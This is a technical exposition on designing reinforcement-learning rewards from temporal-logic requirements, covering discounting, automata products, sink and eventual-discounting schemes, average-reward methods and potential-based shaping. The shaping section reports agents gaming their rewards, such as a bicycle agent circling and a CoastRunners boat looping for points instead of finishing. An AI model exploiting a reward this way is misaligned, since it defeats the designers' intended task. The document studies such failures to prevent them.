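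A tiny change in a transition probability can change the chance of finishing from 0 to 1. A robot that keeps trying a door will never get through if the door never opens, but almost surely will if each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The discounted return is nearly the same in both cases. Alur and colleagues use this contrast to show that no translation into discounted rewards can guarantee that every sufficiently good policy for the reward is also nearly optimal for reaching the goal. Their result covers a broader class of translations, in which the designer may also modify the MDP, as long as each step of the new MDP uses at most one step of the original.

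The theorem does not apply to undiscounted rewards. Alur and colleagues give such a reward, which is 1 on every step after the agent has reached the goal and 0 before that, and they measure its long-run average. Every run that reaches the goal has an average of 1, so the expected average equals the probability of finishing for any transition probabilities. But arriving late does not lower the average, so the agent again has no incentive to finish sooner.

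### Why each finite MDP has a good enough discount factor

In the counterexample, the transition probabilities are chosen after the designer has fixed γ. If the MDP is fixed first, some γ is always high enough. We can show this by comparing a policy that is optimal for the discounted arrival reward with one that maximises the probability of finishing. Let P* be that maximum probability, and let N be the number of steps the second policy takes before the step on which it arrives.

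A successful run has a return of γ^N, which is at least 1 − (1 − γ)N. The second policy's expected return is therefore at least P* − (1 − γ)M, where M is the expected value of N, counting failed runs as 0. The discounted optimum has at least this expected return, and no policy's discounted return can exceed its probability of finishing. A policy that is optimal for the discounted reward therefore finishes with probability at least

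P* − (1 − γ)M.

A designer can use this bound with only a rough estimate of how long the task takes. If a policy with the best chance of finishing needs at most 200 steps on average, then setting γ = 0.9999 lowers the chance of finishing by at most two percentage points. The bound is consistent with the theorem because M depends on the transition probabilities and has no upper limit when they are unknown.

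To lose none of the chance of finishing, the designer also needs to know the gap between P* and the next-highest probability of finishing among policies that choose one fixed action in each state. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that this gap must be positive, since a finite MDP has only finitely many such policies. Both the arrival reward and reachability have an optimal policy of this type. If (1 − γ)M is smaller than the gap, every such policy that is optimal for the discounted reward also maximises the chance of finishing. In the example with the 10-step delay, the gap is 0.1 and M is 10, so any γ above 0.99 is enough, which is slightly stricter than the exact threshold of 0.9895.

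The gap can be extremely small. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that if two policies' probabilities of finishing differ in any state, the differences summed over all states are at least (2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D measures how finely the transition probabilities divide. For the courier's MDP with the lift and the annexe, which has six states, eight actions and D = 10, this bound is below 10^(−128). The actual gap from the depot is 0.05, the risk of failure when the robot takes the lift. The worst-case formula is therefore no help in choosing γ, and a designer who can estimate the real risks and delays will do much better.

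Once γ is close enough to 1, discounting also determines whether the agent should act or wait. Hahn and colleagues refer to a theorem on Blackwell-optimal policies, which remain optimal for every discount factor above some threshold. For the arrival reward, the expected return near γ = 1 is approximately the probability of finishing minus (1 − γ) times the expected delay in successful runs. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore first maximises the probability of finishing and then minimises the delay, the order Teichteil-Königsbuch recommends.

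## Choosing a reward for a task that must be finished again and again

For a task that has to be finished once, every finite MDP has a discount factor high enough to make the arrival reward safe. For repeated tasks, the natural extension is to give a reward of 1 for every marked transition, which for the courier means every delivery. But an agent that maximises this reward may choose a fast policy that risks failing permanently over a slower one that delivers forever, and raising the discount factor makes this worse.

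### Why counting deliveries fails

Hahn and colleagues compare a steady policy with a gamble. The steady policy is certain to take a marked transition every ten steps. The gamble has a 0.5 probability of taking one on every step and otherwise never takes any. The steady policy meets the Büchi condition with probability 1 and the gamble with probability 0.5, yet the gamble earns a higher average reward per step, 0.5 compared with 0.1.

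If the first marked transition occurs on the first step, the discounted return is 1/(1 − γ^10) for the steady policy and 0.5/(1 − γ) for the gamble.

| γ | Steady policy | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 500 |

With a single task, a higher γ helped because it reduced how much reward the agent lost by finishing later. When the task repeats, a higher γ also gives more weight to later rewards, which the gamble collects five times as fast on average. A γ below 0.5 would select the steady policy in this example, but an agent that discounts so heavily will take large risks elsewhere to finish sooner.

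*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an even smaller example. Action A leads to a marked state that the agent revisits every two steps. Action B leads with probability α to a marked state that the agent revisits on every step, and otherwise to a dead end. A's return is 1/(1 − γ²) and B's is α/(1 − γ), so B's is higher whenever γ is above 1/α − 1. If α is 0.9, any γ above about 0.11 makes the agent accept a 10 per cent risk of failing forever, although A carries no risk.

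### Two counterexamples to an earlier scheme

In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed a scheme that also included penalties. They expressed the requirement as a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs, each consisting of a set of "bad" transitions and a set of "good" ones. A run satisfies the requirement if, for at least one pair, it takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. Each pair had its own reward function, positive for good transitions and negative for bad ones. According to Hahn and colleagues, Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy succeeds almost surely, then for at least one pair, every policy that maximises the reward also does so, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor high enough. Hahn and colleagues give two counterexamples to this claim.

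The first is a grid of two rows and two columns. The agent starts in one corner, and the diagonally opposite corner is forbidden. It succeeds by resting forever in either of the other two cells. The action *go* takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The agent can guarantee success by taking *go* once and then resting where it arrives.

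However, each pair rewards resting in only one of the two cells. An agent trained on one pair's reward will therefore leave the other cell and try again, risking entry into the forbidden corner. Suppose p is 0.5 and x is the agent's chance of reaching the rewarded cell. It gets there directly with probability 0.5. With probability 0.5 × 0.5 it visits the other cell and returns to the start, so x = 0.5 + 0.25x, which gives x = 2/3. The agent therefore fails a third of the time, although it could always complete the task.

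The other counterexample has a single pair with an empty bad set, so there are no penalties to adjust. The agent can choose a safe action that guarantees success or a risky one that leads with probability p to a cell where it can collect rewards more often. If p is above 1/2, the risky action has the higher average reward and, for a discount factor close enough to 1, the higher discounted return.

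### Tracking the requirement with a product MDP

Before assigning rewards, the designer needs to know which transitions to mark, and a robot's position may not be enough to identify them. For example, if the robot must visit the north door and then the south door, again and again, its progress depends on which door it visited last. An automaton can track this, as the counter did for several must-finish tags.

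In the product MDP, each state is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the original MDP and q is a state of the automaton. When the agent acts, s changes according to the original MDP's transition probabilities, and q changes according to labels on the states, such as "north door". A transition of the product is marked if it makes the automaton take an accepting transition. An optimal policy can choose each action from the current pair alone, so in the original MDP it needs only finite memory.

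*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that must keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger. It must also avoid a danger zone and tell an adult if the baby wakes up. The automaton for these rules has 47 states and the robot moves on a grid of 20 cells, so the product has 940 states.

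The type of automaton matters too. A deterministic Büchi automaton always has exactly one next state, but it cannot express some requirements, such as F G done, which requires "done" to hold forever from some point on. To express this, it would have to determine from the steps so far whether the current stretch of "done" will be the last. A deterministic Rabin automaton can express F G done, but it may need several pairs, as in the grid example. A general nondeterministic Büchi automaton can also express it, but choosing correctly between its possible next states may require knowledge of the future.

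Hahn and colleagues therefore use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which make no more choices once they have taken an accepting transition. In the product, the agent makes the earlier choices as extra actions. Voloshin and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must eventually stay in a yellow zone forever. The automaton starts in a waiting state. When the robot judges that it can stay in the zone forever, it moves the automaton to an accepting state. If the robot then leaves the zone, the automaton enters a trap.

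The agent cannot undo a wrong guess during a run, but it can guess differently in the next training episode. A robot that commits too early may later settle in the yellow zone and meet the requirement even though the automaton is in its trap. A policy's chance of success in the product can therefore be lower than its true chance, but never higher. For the automata that Hahn and colleagues use, the best achievable chance in the product equals the best achievable true chance.

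### A rewarded sink behind every marked transition

Hahn and colleagues fix the counting reward by adding one absorbing state, the sink, to the product. The designer chooses a number ζ between 0 and 1. Each marked transition then leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and proceeds as before with probability ζ. The agent maximises its probability of reaching the sink. In a simulator, the designer can implement this by ending the episode with probability 1 − ζ after each marked transition, and giving a reward of 1 when it ends this way.

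A run with k marked transitions misses the sink with probability ζ^k. A run that would take infinitely many marked transitions misses it with probability 0, however far apart those transitions are. The steady policy therefore reaches the sink with probability 1 and the gamble reaches it with probability 0.5. These equal their probabilities of meeting the Büchi condition.

Suppose a robot always takes the stairs, and let x be its chance of reaching the sink from the hall. Each attempt delivers the parcel with probability 0.9, after which the robot enters the sink with probability 1 − ζ or returns for another parcel with probability ζ. So x = 0.9(1 − ζ + ζx), which gives x ≈ 0.474 for ζ = 0.9, 0.083 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.009 for ζ = 0.999. These values overestimate the true chance of delivering forever, which is 0. But a robot that always drives reaches the sink with probability 1, so driving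 scores higher than taking the stairs for every ζ.

Hahn and colleagues prove that every finite MDP has a threshold below 1 such that, for any ζ above it, a policy that maximises the chance of reaching the sink also maximises the chance of meeting the requirement. If some policy meets the requirement almost surely, any ζ between 0 and 1 works.

The proof covers policies that choose one fixed action in each product state, since there is always an optimal policy of this kind. Under such a policy, the run eventually settles in a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. If the group contains a marked transition, the run reaches the sink almost surely. If not, it can reach the sink only through marked transitions that it takes before settling.

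Let a be the policy's true chance of success and f the expected number of marked transitions before the run settles. A run that takes k marked transitions before settling has probability 1 − ζ^k of entering the sink by then, which is at most k(1 − ζ). The policy's chance of reaching the sink is therefore at least a and at most a + (1 − ζ)f. As with the arrival reward, there is a positive gap between the best chance of success and the next best. If (1 − ζ)f is smaller than this gap for every policy, no inferior policy can have a higher chance of reaching the sink than the best one.

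If some policy succeeds almost surely, it reaches the sink with probability 1. Any other policy that reaches the sink with probability 1 must also succeed almost surely, because a reachable group without marked transitions would leave some chance of missing the sink. So every ζ works in this case.

When no policy is certain to succeed, a low ζ can reward a worse policy more than a better one. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.5 and takes no marked transitions when it fails. A second policy takes 20 marked transitions, after which it succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise reaches a dead end. At ζ = 0.9, the second policy reaches the sink with probability 0.93, and the first with probability 0.5. The first policy is more likely to reach the sink only if ζ is above about 0.991. The proof's condition, 20(1 − ζ) < 0.1, is slightly stricter and requires ζ above 0.995.

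### Why even a correct reward can be hard to learn

Hahn and colleagues tested the effect of ζ on a 41-state model called "deferred". The agent makes a single choice between two chains of states. Every transition on chain a is marked, but the chain ends in a region with no marked transitions. Chain b has no marked transitions itself, but it leads to a region where the agent can take marked transitions forever. Choosing b is right and succeeds with certainty, so by the theorem every ζ should work.

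Q-learning ran for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ, and the results were averaged over five experiments. When ζ was close to 0, the learner rated the chains as equally good and mixed them, which gave a success probability of 0.5. As ζ rose, the learner began to tell the chains apart and the success probability jumped to 1. The estimate for chain a kept falling but reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

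The learner confuses the chains because a low ζ makes their values almost equal. If chain a has 20 marked transitions, its chance of reaching the sink is 1 − ζ^20:

| ζ | Value of 20 marked transitions before a dead end | Average number of marked transitions per reward on a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 10,000 |

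Chain b has a value of 1 throughout. At ζ = 0.5 the two chains' values differ by only one part in a million, but at ζ = 0.99 the difference is easy to see. However, a higher ζ makes rewards rarer. With ζ = 0.9999, even an episode with 80 marked transitions would reach the sink less than one time in a hundred.

Reaching the sink is a task that must be finished once, so without discounting, waiting can again have the same value as acting. Hahn and colleagues describe a state with two actions that both return to it, but only one is marked. Both actions have value 1, yet an agent that always takes the unmarked one fails. Their tool, Mungojerrie, chooses at random among the actions with the highest value.

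If some policy is certain to succeed, a designer can instead give a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the sink. A policy then reaches the sink almost surely exactly when it meets the Büchi condition almost surely, and every other policy has an expected total reward of minus infinity. The results on stochastic shortest paths therefore apply for any ζ, without discounting. At ζ = 0.9, a courier that starts at the depot and always drives makes ten deliveries on average before it enters the sink, which takes about 36 steps. Waiting lowers the expected total reward, so it no longer ties with driving.

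### Discounting only when a reward arrives

In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) made rewards frequent again by keeping the sink but giving a reward of 1 for every marked transition, whether or not it leads to the sink. Each marked transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, and a run can enter the sink only once. The chance of reaching the sink is therefore 1 − ζ times the expected total reward, so both rewards have the same optimal policies.

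The designer can then leave out the sink. The chance that a run has not entered it after i marked transitions is ζ^i, so the next marked transition can earn a reward of ζ^i instead. The agent discounts only when it earns a reward, however many steps pass in between. At ζ = 0.9, the steady policy has an expected return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the gamble has an expected return of 5.

Voloshin and colleagues arrived at nearly the same rule, which they call eventual discounting. The agent receives 1 in each marked state and multiplies later rewards by γ only after leaving such a state. They also give an explicit limit on the loss. Let O be the average number of visits to marked states in a policy's failing runs, and let O_max be its largest value among the policies under consideration. Then maximising the return lowers the chance of success by at most

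2 · log(1/γ) · O_max.

For example, a courier that always takes the stairs makes nine deliveries on average before it falls. If no policy averages more deliveries in its failing runs, setting γ = 0.999 limits the loss to about 0.018.

O_max is finite if the agent chooses among finitely many policies, but can be infinite otherwise. If the courier takes the stairs for one parcel in a thousand and drives with the rest, it falls after about 10,000 deliveries on average, and this average grows without limit as it takes the stairs less often. At γ = 0.99, the courier's return is 99 per cent of the maximum, even though it will almost surely end up stuck. A nearly optimal return therefore does not imply a nearly optimal chance of delivering forever. Voloshin and colleagues suspect that this is unavoidable without strong assumptions about the MDP. They suggest requiring the right behaviour only for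 a long but finite time.

Rewards are still sparse early in training because an untrained agent rarely completes a whole round of the task. Voloshin and colleagues use the known automaton to learn more from each step. When the robot reaches the yellow zone, for example, the learner also records what would have happened if the automaton had been in each of its other states. This extends the earlier idea of updating every position of the counter at once to automata with guesses and to algorithms that train a policy directly. It noticeably improved learning in every test environment except a driving simulator. In the environments with continuous states, they could judge the final policies only by watching them, because nobody had a general way to calculate the policies' chances of success.

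### Two discount factors

If unmarked steps have no discount, the agent has no incentive to act now instead of later. Bozkurt and colleagues discount these steps very slightly. Their reward is 1 − γ_B in each marked state and 0 elsewhere. The agent multiplies later rewards by γ_B after a marked state and by γ after any other state.

A policy's value provably approaches its chance of meeting the Büchi condition as the discount factors γ and γ_B approach 1, provided that γ does so much faster than γ_B, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. Above some threshold for γ, an optimal policy for this reward also has the highest chance of meeting the condition.

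The ratio matters because it affects whether the steady policy's value exceeds the gamble's value of 0.5. The steady policy has nine unmarked steps between marked states, so its value from a marked state is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B · γ^9).

| γ, with γ_B = 0.99 | Value of the steady policy |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.53 |
| 0.9999 | 0.92 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 |

When the two factors are equal, the scheme is the counting reward rescaled, and it fails in the same way. Bozkurt and colleagues used 0.99 and 0.99999 in their experiments, which is more than enough here. But if the steady policy needed 1,000 steps per round, its value under these settings would be about 0.504, barely higher than the gamble's. A designer therefore has to know roughly how long a round takes.

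Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme on a grid where the robot moves sideways by mistake 20 per cent of the time. The shortest route from one corner to a safe resting place passes a cell where a slip is dangerous. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that almost surely avoids the danger. In the nursery example, it learned to go directly to the adult when the baby was awake and back to the charger when the baby was asleep.

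### Why the higher factor should stay below 1

Setting γ to 1 would remove the penalty for long rounds, and several later papers do this. The difficulty lies in the Bellman equation, which relates each state's value to the values of the states that can follow. For a fixed policy, it is

- V(s) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · Σ_s′ P(s, s′) V(s′) if s is marked
- V(s) = γ · Σ_s′ P(s, s′) V(s′) if s is not marked,

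where P(s, s′) is the probability that the policy moves the agent from s to s′.

In the stuck state, the equation is V = γV, which has only the solution 0 if γ is below 1 but is satisfied by any number if γ is 1. In the second case, an error in the stuck state's value spreads to other states. Suppose the courier always takes the stairs, γ_B is 0.99, and the stuck state has value c. The hall's value x then satisfies x = 0.9(0.01 + 0.99x) + 0.1c. The true value, c = 0, gives x = 0.083, the same as the sink scheme with ζ = 0.99. With c = 1, x is exactly 1, so the stairs look as good as driving. A program that starts with every value at 1 will never correct this error.

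*Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (Xuan and Wang, 2024) shows that starting the repeated updates from 0 solves the problem for a fixed policy. The solution is unique if the value is 0 in every group of states that contains no marked state and that the agent can never leave. These updates keep those values at 0, and the discount in the marked states gradually shrinks the error in every state that can lead to one.

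They also bound the speed of convergence. For the courier that always takes the stairs, their formula guarantees an error below 1 per cent after about 138,000 updates, though about 120 are enough in practice. The guarantee does not cover a learner that is also choosing its actions, which can still overvalue waiting, as in the annexe.

### Averages that ignore how often the agent delivers

All these discounted schemes need a parameter close enough to 1, and how close depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. As with reachability, no discounted reward can avoid this dependence. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) therefore translates the requirement into a long-run average reward. The translation preserves optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

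The reward has to depend on the past. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depended only on the current transition, a car that visited once and then stayed away would have the same long-run average reward as one that never visited, because a single visit doesn't affect the average. They therefore assign rewards with a reward machine, which can record the visit.

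Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible. In each state of an end component with a marked transition, Le and colleagues fix one action so that following these actions forever meets the requirement. The courier's component consists of the depot, the hall and the delivered state, and the fixed actions are *accept*, *drive* and *return*. After entering the component, the robot receives 1 per step as long as it follows these actions. If it deviates, it receives nothing from then on. The reward depends on the actions because giving 1 for every step in the component would let a robot that idles at the depot forever earn the highest possible average. A successful robot has an average of 1 whether it delivers every three steps or every thousand.

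If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the reward machine also records every transition that has occurred. It uses this record to select the actions to reward, and revises the selection when a new transition appears. This makes the machine exponentially large in the number of possible transitions. With 30, it may have to distinguish about a billion different records.

In exchange, a policy with a nearly optimal average reward also has a nearly optimal chance of success. A policy's average never exceeds its chance of success, and the best average equals the best chance, so a policy within 0.01 of the best average is also within 0.01 of the best chance. The sink scheme lacks this guarantee because it gives policies credit for deliveries they make before failing, so their average can exceed their chance of success. Without that credit, a courier that takes the stairs for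 one parcel in a thousand has an average of 0, although a learner may have to watch it for a very long time to find out.

### When the counting reward is enough

The counting reward fails when the agent can lose the ability to finish. If the agent can always recover, maximising the average number of marked transitions works. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (preprint 2025, journal version March 2026) develops this case. The MDP must be communicating, meaning that from every state, some policy can reach every other state. The courier's MDP would qualify if someone always pulled the robot out after a fall and every other state had a way back.

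The requirement must also be an absolute liveness property, meaning that a run that satisfies it still does if any finite sequence of steps is added to the beginning. "Deliver infinitely often" qualifies, but "never take the stairs" does not, because the added steps could include taking the stairs. In a communicating MDP, the highest probability of meeting such a requirement is either 0 or 1.

Even then, the product may not be communicating, because the agent can't undo a wrong guess. The remedy is an extra action that resets the automaton to its initial state for a negative reward, c. The penalty has to be large enough to deter the agent from resetting forever. For example, suppose a policy repeats a ten-step cycle in which it collects nine rewards of 1 by guessing wrongly and then resets. Its average reward is (9 + c)/10. If the best policy that meets the requirement averages 0.1, c has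 to be below −8. The proof gives a sufficient limit of −1 divided by the lowest long-run frequency of resets among policies that keep resetting. In this example, that limit would be −10. In general, the designer doesn't know this frequency.

With a suitable c, every policy that depends only on the current product state and has the highest average meets the requirement with the highest possible probability. Policies with unlimited memory can evade the penalty. For example, an agent that must eventually stay in a state a could visit it for one step and reset, then for two steps and reset, then for three, and so on. The resets become so rare that the agent has the same average as one that stays, even though it never stops resetting.

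The experiments compare this method with the sink scheme and the two-discount scheme on communicating MDPs. They ran 200 random parameter settings per method on each example, and the agents trained for 10 million steps per setting without resets. On many examples, no setting of the older schemes produced a successful policy, while the new method had settings that succeeded with probability 1 on every example. This difference mainly shows the effect of resets, since the older schemes also learned optimal policies when training restarted them regularly. The fastest method then varied by example. On one grid with 1,296 states, the new method took 16 seconds and the other two took about three seconds each. On a 16-state example, the new method took one second, the sink scheme took 20, and the two-discount scheme took ten.

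The same work includes an example of a robot with other things to do besides the required task. Suppose it earns 1 for each step it spends in one state but must visit another infinitely often, and each visit takes two steps that earn nothing. If it makes a visit after every k rewarded steps, its average reward is k/(k + 2), which increases with k. The robot can average 1 only if k keeps growing, which means it waits longer and longer between visits. This behavior still meets the liveness requirement, but few designers would want it. To prevent it, the reward machine occasionally starts a penalty that continues until the robot takes a marked transition. In the test of this example, the robot earned 0.999 per step and met the requirement with probability 1.

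For a designer choosing among these schemes, the main differences are as follows.

| Scheme | Guarantee for the optimal policy | What to set | What goes wrong if it is set badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per marked transition, ordinary discounting | none in general | γ | a high γ favours frequent deliveries over certain ones; a low γ favours speed |
| Rewarded sink | best chance of success for ζ above a threshold, or for any ζ if success can be certain | ζ | too low: deliveries before a dead end look like success; too high: rewards become rare |
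| Discounting only when a reward arrives | same as for the sink | ζ (called γ in eventual discounting) | too low: same as for the sink; at any setting, waiting can tie with acting |
| Two discount factors | best chance of success above an unknown threshold | γ_B and γ | γ too low: slow but certain policies lose value; γ = 1: false values can persist |
| Average reward with memory of past transitions | best chance of success in any finite MDP; near-optimal policies carry over | no numerical parameter; a list of possible transitions makes the machine much smaller | a wrong list can reward the wrong actions; without a list, the memory grows exponentially |
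| Average number of marked transitions, with costly resets | best chance of success for absolute liveness in communicating MDPs | c | penalty too small: the agent keeps resetting to collect rewards |

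## Adding progress rewards without making cycles pay

The rewards described so far for single and repeated tasks arrive only when the agent reaches the goal or takes a marked transition, which an untrained agent may almost never do. For example, a robot that must pick the right one of four directions twenty times in a row succeeds about once in a trillion attempts if it picks at random. Until it first succeeds, it gets the same reward for a good start as for a bad one. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, such as moving closer to the goal or reaching a waypoint. This practice, called reward shaping, can make learning much faster. But if the agent can undo its progress, it may be able to collect the same reward repeatedly.

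### Agents that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

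Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced failures like this to the form of the progress reward. Another of their cases was a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball. In the lecture *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes how such a robot "vibrates" beside the ball, touching it continually but never trying to score.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports a similar result in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

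Designers still have to guard against this. In *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), a humanoid robot learning to kick receives a small reward for every time step it stays upright. The designers made this reward ten times smaller until the robot touches the ball, so that it cannot earn a high total by standing still.

### Adding up the reward around a loop

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the work of Ng and colleagues, gives a numerical example of the bicycle's problem. The bicycle moves along a row of four places, with the goal just beyond the last. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and entering the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so each round trip between neighbouring places gives a total of 1. Without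 discounting, the bicycle can collect any amount by repeating these trips, but it can collect the 100 only once.

Discounting prevents this only if γ is low enough. At γ = 0.99, riding back and forth forever from the first place has a return of about 51, compared with about 103 for riding to the goal. At γ = 0.999, the returns are about 501 and 106, so the best policy never finishes.

A designer who has the state graph can look for such loops before training by listing the loops, adding up the progress reward around each, and subtracting any step penalties. Without discounting, an agent can keep gaining reward by repeating any loop with a positive total. The designer only needs to check loops that repeat no state before returning to the start, because every other loop splits into these. Large graphs may contain too many loops to list, but the designer can reverse the sign of each step's net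 reward and run the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, which detects loops with a negative total.

If the agent has to repeat a task, the loops in which it completes the task should have a positive total reward. To check that no other loops do, the designer can remove the marked transitions from the graph and look for any remaining positive loops.

The choice of state variables can hide a loop. If the boat's state includes its score, no state ever repeats, because the score keeps rising. The designer should leave out variables that affect neither later transitions nor later rewards. The time until each target reappears does affect later rewards, so it has to stay in.

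If outcomes are random, the agent may not be able to follow a chosen loop, so the designer has to look for an end component that has no marked transitions and in which some policy earns a positive average reward.

### Paying for differences in potential

Ng and colleagues give a form of progress reward that passes the loop test automatically. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

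F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains when the potential rises enough and has to pay the gain back when it falls. We can see this by adding up the progress rewards over n steps:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + ... + γ^(n−1)[γΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_(n−1))] = γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once with the same weight, so these terms cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γ^n Φ(s_n) tends to zero as n grows. The progress rewards of every infinite run from s_0 therefore add up to −Φ(s_0), whatever the agent does.

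Suppose a robot can walk around four rooms, A, B, C and D, with potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. The table compares the potential-based reward with a simple reward of 3 for each move towards the goal.

| Move | 3 for approaching, 0 for leaving | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 | Same, after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.16 |
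| C to D | 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.701 |
| D to A | 0 | −9 | −9 | −6.561 |
| Value of one lap | 9 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lap starting in B has a discounted value of 3 × (0.9⁴ − 1), or about −1.03. Over infinitely many laps the total is −3, the same as the robot would get from B by doing anything else.

Parr notes that designers sometimes leave the discount factor γ out of F. If the agent still discounts its rewards, the shaping rewards around a cycle no longer cancel. The rewards for the lap from A are 3, 3, 3 and −9, which sum to 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 − 6.561, or about 1.57, after discounting. The total is positive again because the −9 comes last and is discounted most. The must-finish reward omits γ in the same way, with potential −1 in tagged states and 0 elsewhere, which is why it penalises time spent in tagged states.

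### What the theorem guarantees

The progress rewards add −Φ(s) to the return of every policy that starts in s, so they cannot change which policy is best. The optimal action values with shaping are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), so the actions in each state keep their order. Ng and colleagues proved that an MDP has the same optimal policies with and without potential-based shaping. Klassen adds that the same subtraction applies to the values of every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

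Ng and colleagues also prove that for any added reward F that is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which adding F leads to the wrong policy. For example, suppose two equally long routes join the same two places, and the progress rewards add up to 2 on the upper route and 0 on the lower one. If the task reward is higher by 1 on the lower route, the agent should take the lower route, but the progress rewards make it take the upper one. A potential-based reward cannot cause this error, because its total depends only on a route's start, end and length.

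A designer who knows the MDP can safely use some rewards that are not potential-based. If Klassen's bicycle received 1 instead of 3 for each move towards the goal, a round trip would have a total reward of -1, and riding to the goal would still be optimal. But if the penalty for each move were only 0.4, round trips would have a positive total reward. *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, points out that the potential-based form is the only safe one when the transition probabilities can be anything. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

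The theorem also implies that potential-based shaping cannot replace the task reward. On its own, it gives every policy from s a return of −Φ(s), so a courier would have no reason to prefer driving to waiting or falling down the stairs. In the boat race, the points for hitting targets were the agent's only reward, although DeepMind (2020) describes them as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. Replacing them with potential differences would have removed the incentive to circle, but the agent would still have needed a reward for crossing the finish line.

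### Choosing a potential

Ideally, each state's potential would be the best expected return from that state. Shaping would then make every state's optimal value zero, and Parr notes that an algorithm whose values start at zero would have the right values after one round of updates. A designer who knew these returns would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can help.

Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise in a random one. Their potential was minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the unreliable moves. In another test, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on how many it had already collected. Both potentials made learning faster.

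According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shaping with Φ is equivalent to starting the values at Φ when the learner stores them in a table. The potential acts as a first guess, which training then corrects. A poor guess can slow learning, but it does not change the optimal policy.

Potential-based shaping may speed up learning only slightly on a complicated system. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares two ways of shaping the reward of a walking humanoid robot. One rewards the robot at every step for being in a good state, and the other, which is potential-based, rewards it only for improvement. The robot learned only slightly faster with the potential-based version, but that version was much less sensitive to the size of the rewards, which made it easier to tune.

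### Where the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that a run continues until the last potential has a negligible effect on the return, but training episodes usually stop earlier. In 2017, Marek Grześ showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that shaping can change the optimal policy if episodes end in states with different potentials.

Suppose the courier's potential is the number of metres it has covered, which is 0 in the hall, 4 at the bottom of the stairs and 5 at the customer's door. A delivery earns 1, γ is 0.9, and both a delivery and a fall end the episode. Without shaping, driving is better than taking the stairs, with a value of 0.9375 against 0.9. With shaping, taking the stairs is better, at 5.31 against 5.16. When the robot falls, it receives 3.6 for ending up near the door, and the episode ends before a later step can subtract this reward. Setting the potential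 to 0 whenever an episode ends restores the original values.

Without discounting, the potential of the agent's current state always counts in full toward its total reward. Klassen therefore adds a condition for γ = 1, that every policy reaches the end state almost surely. This excludes policies that may never finish, which are the ones a liveness requirement is meant to rule out. Suppose the potentials are 0 at the depot, 5 in the hall and 0 after delivery. A courier that enters the hall and waits forever collects 5, while one that delivers collects only the task reward of 1. With potentials of −2, −1 and 0, waiting in the hall earns 1 and delivering earns 3, so the courier does better by finishing.

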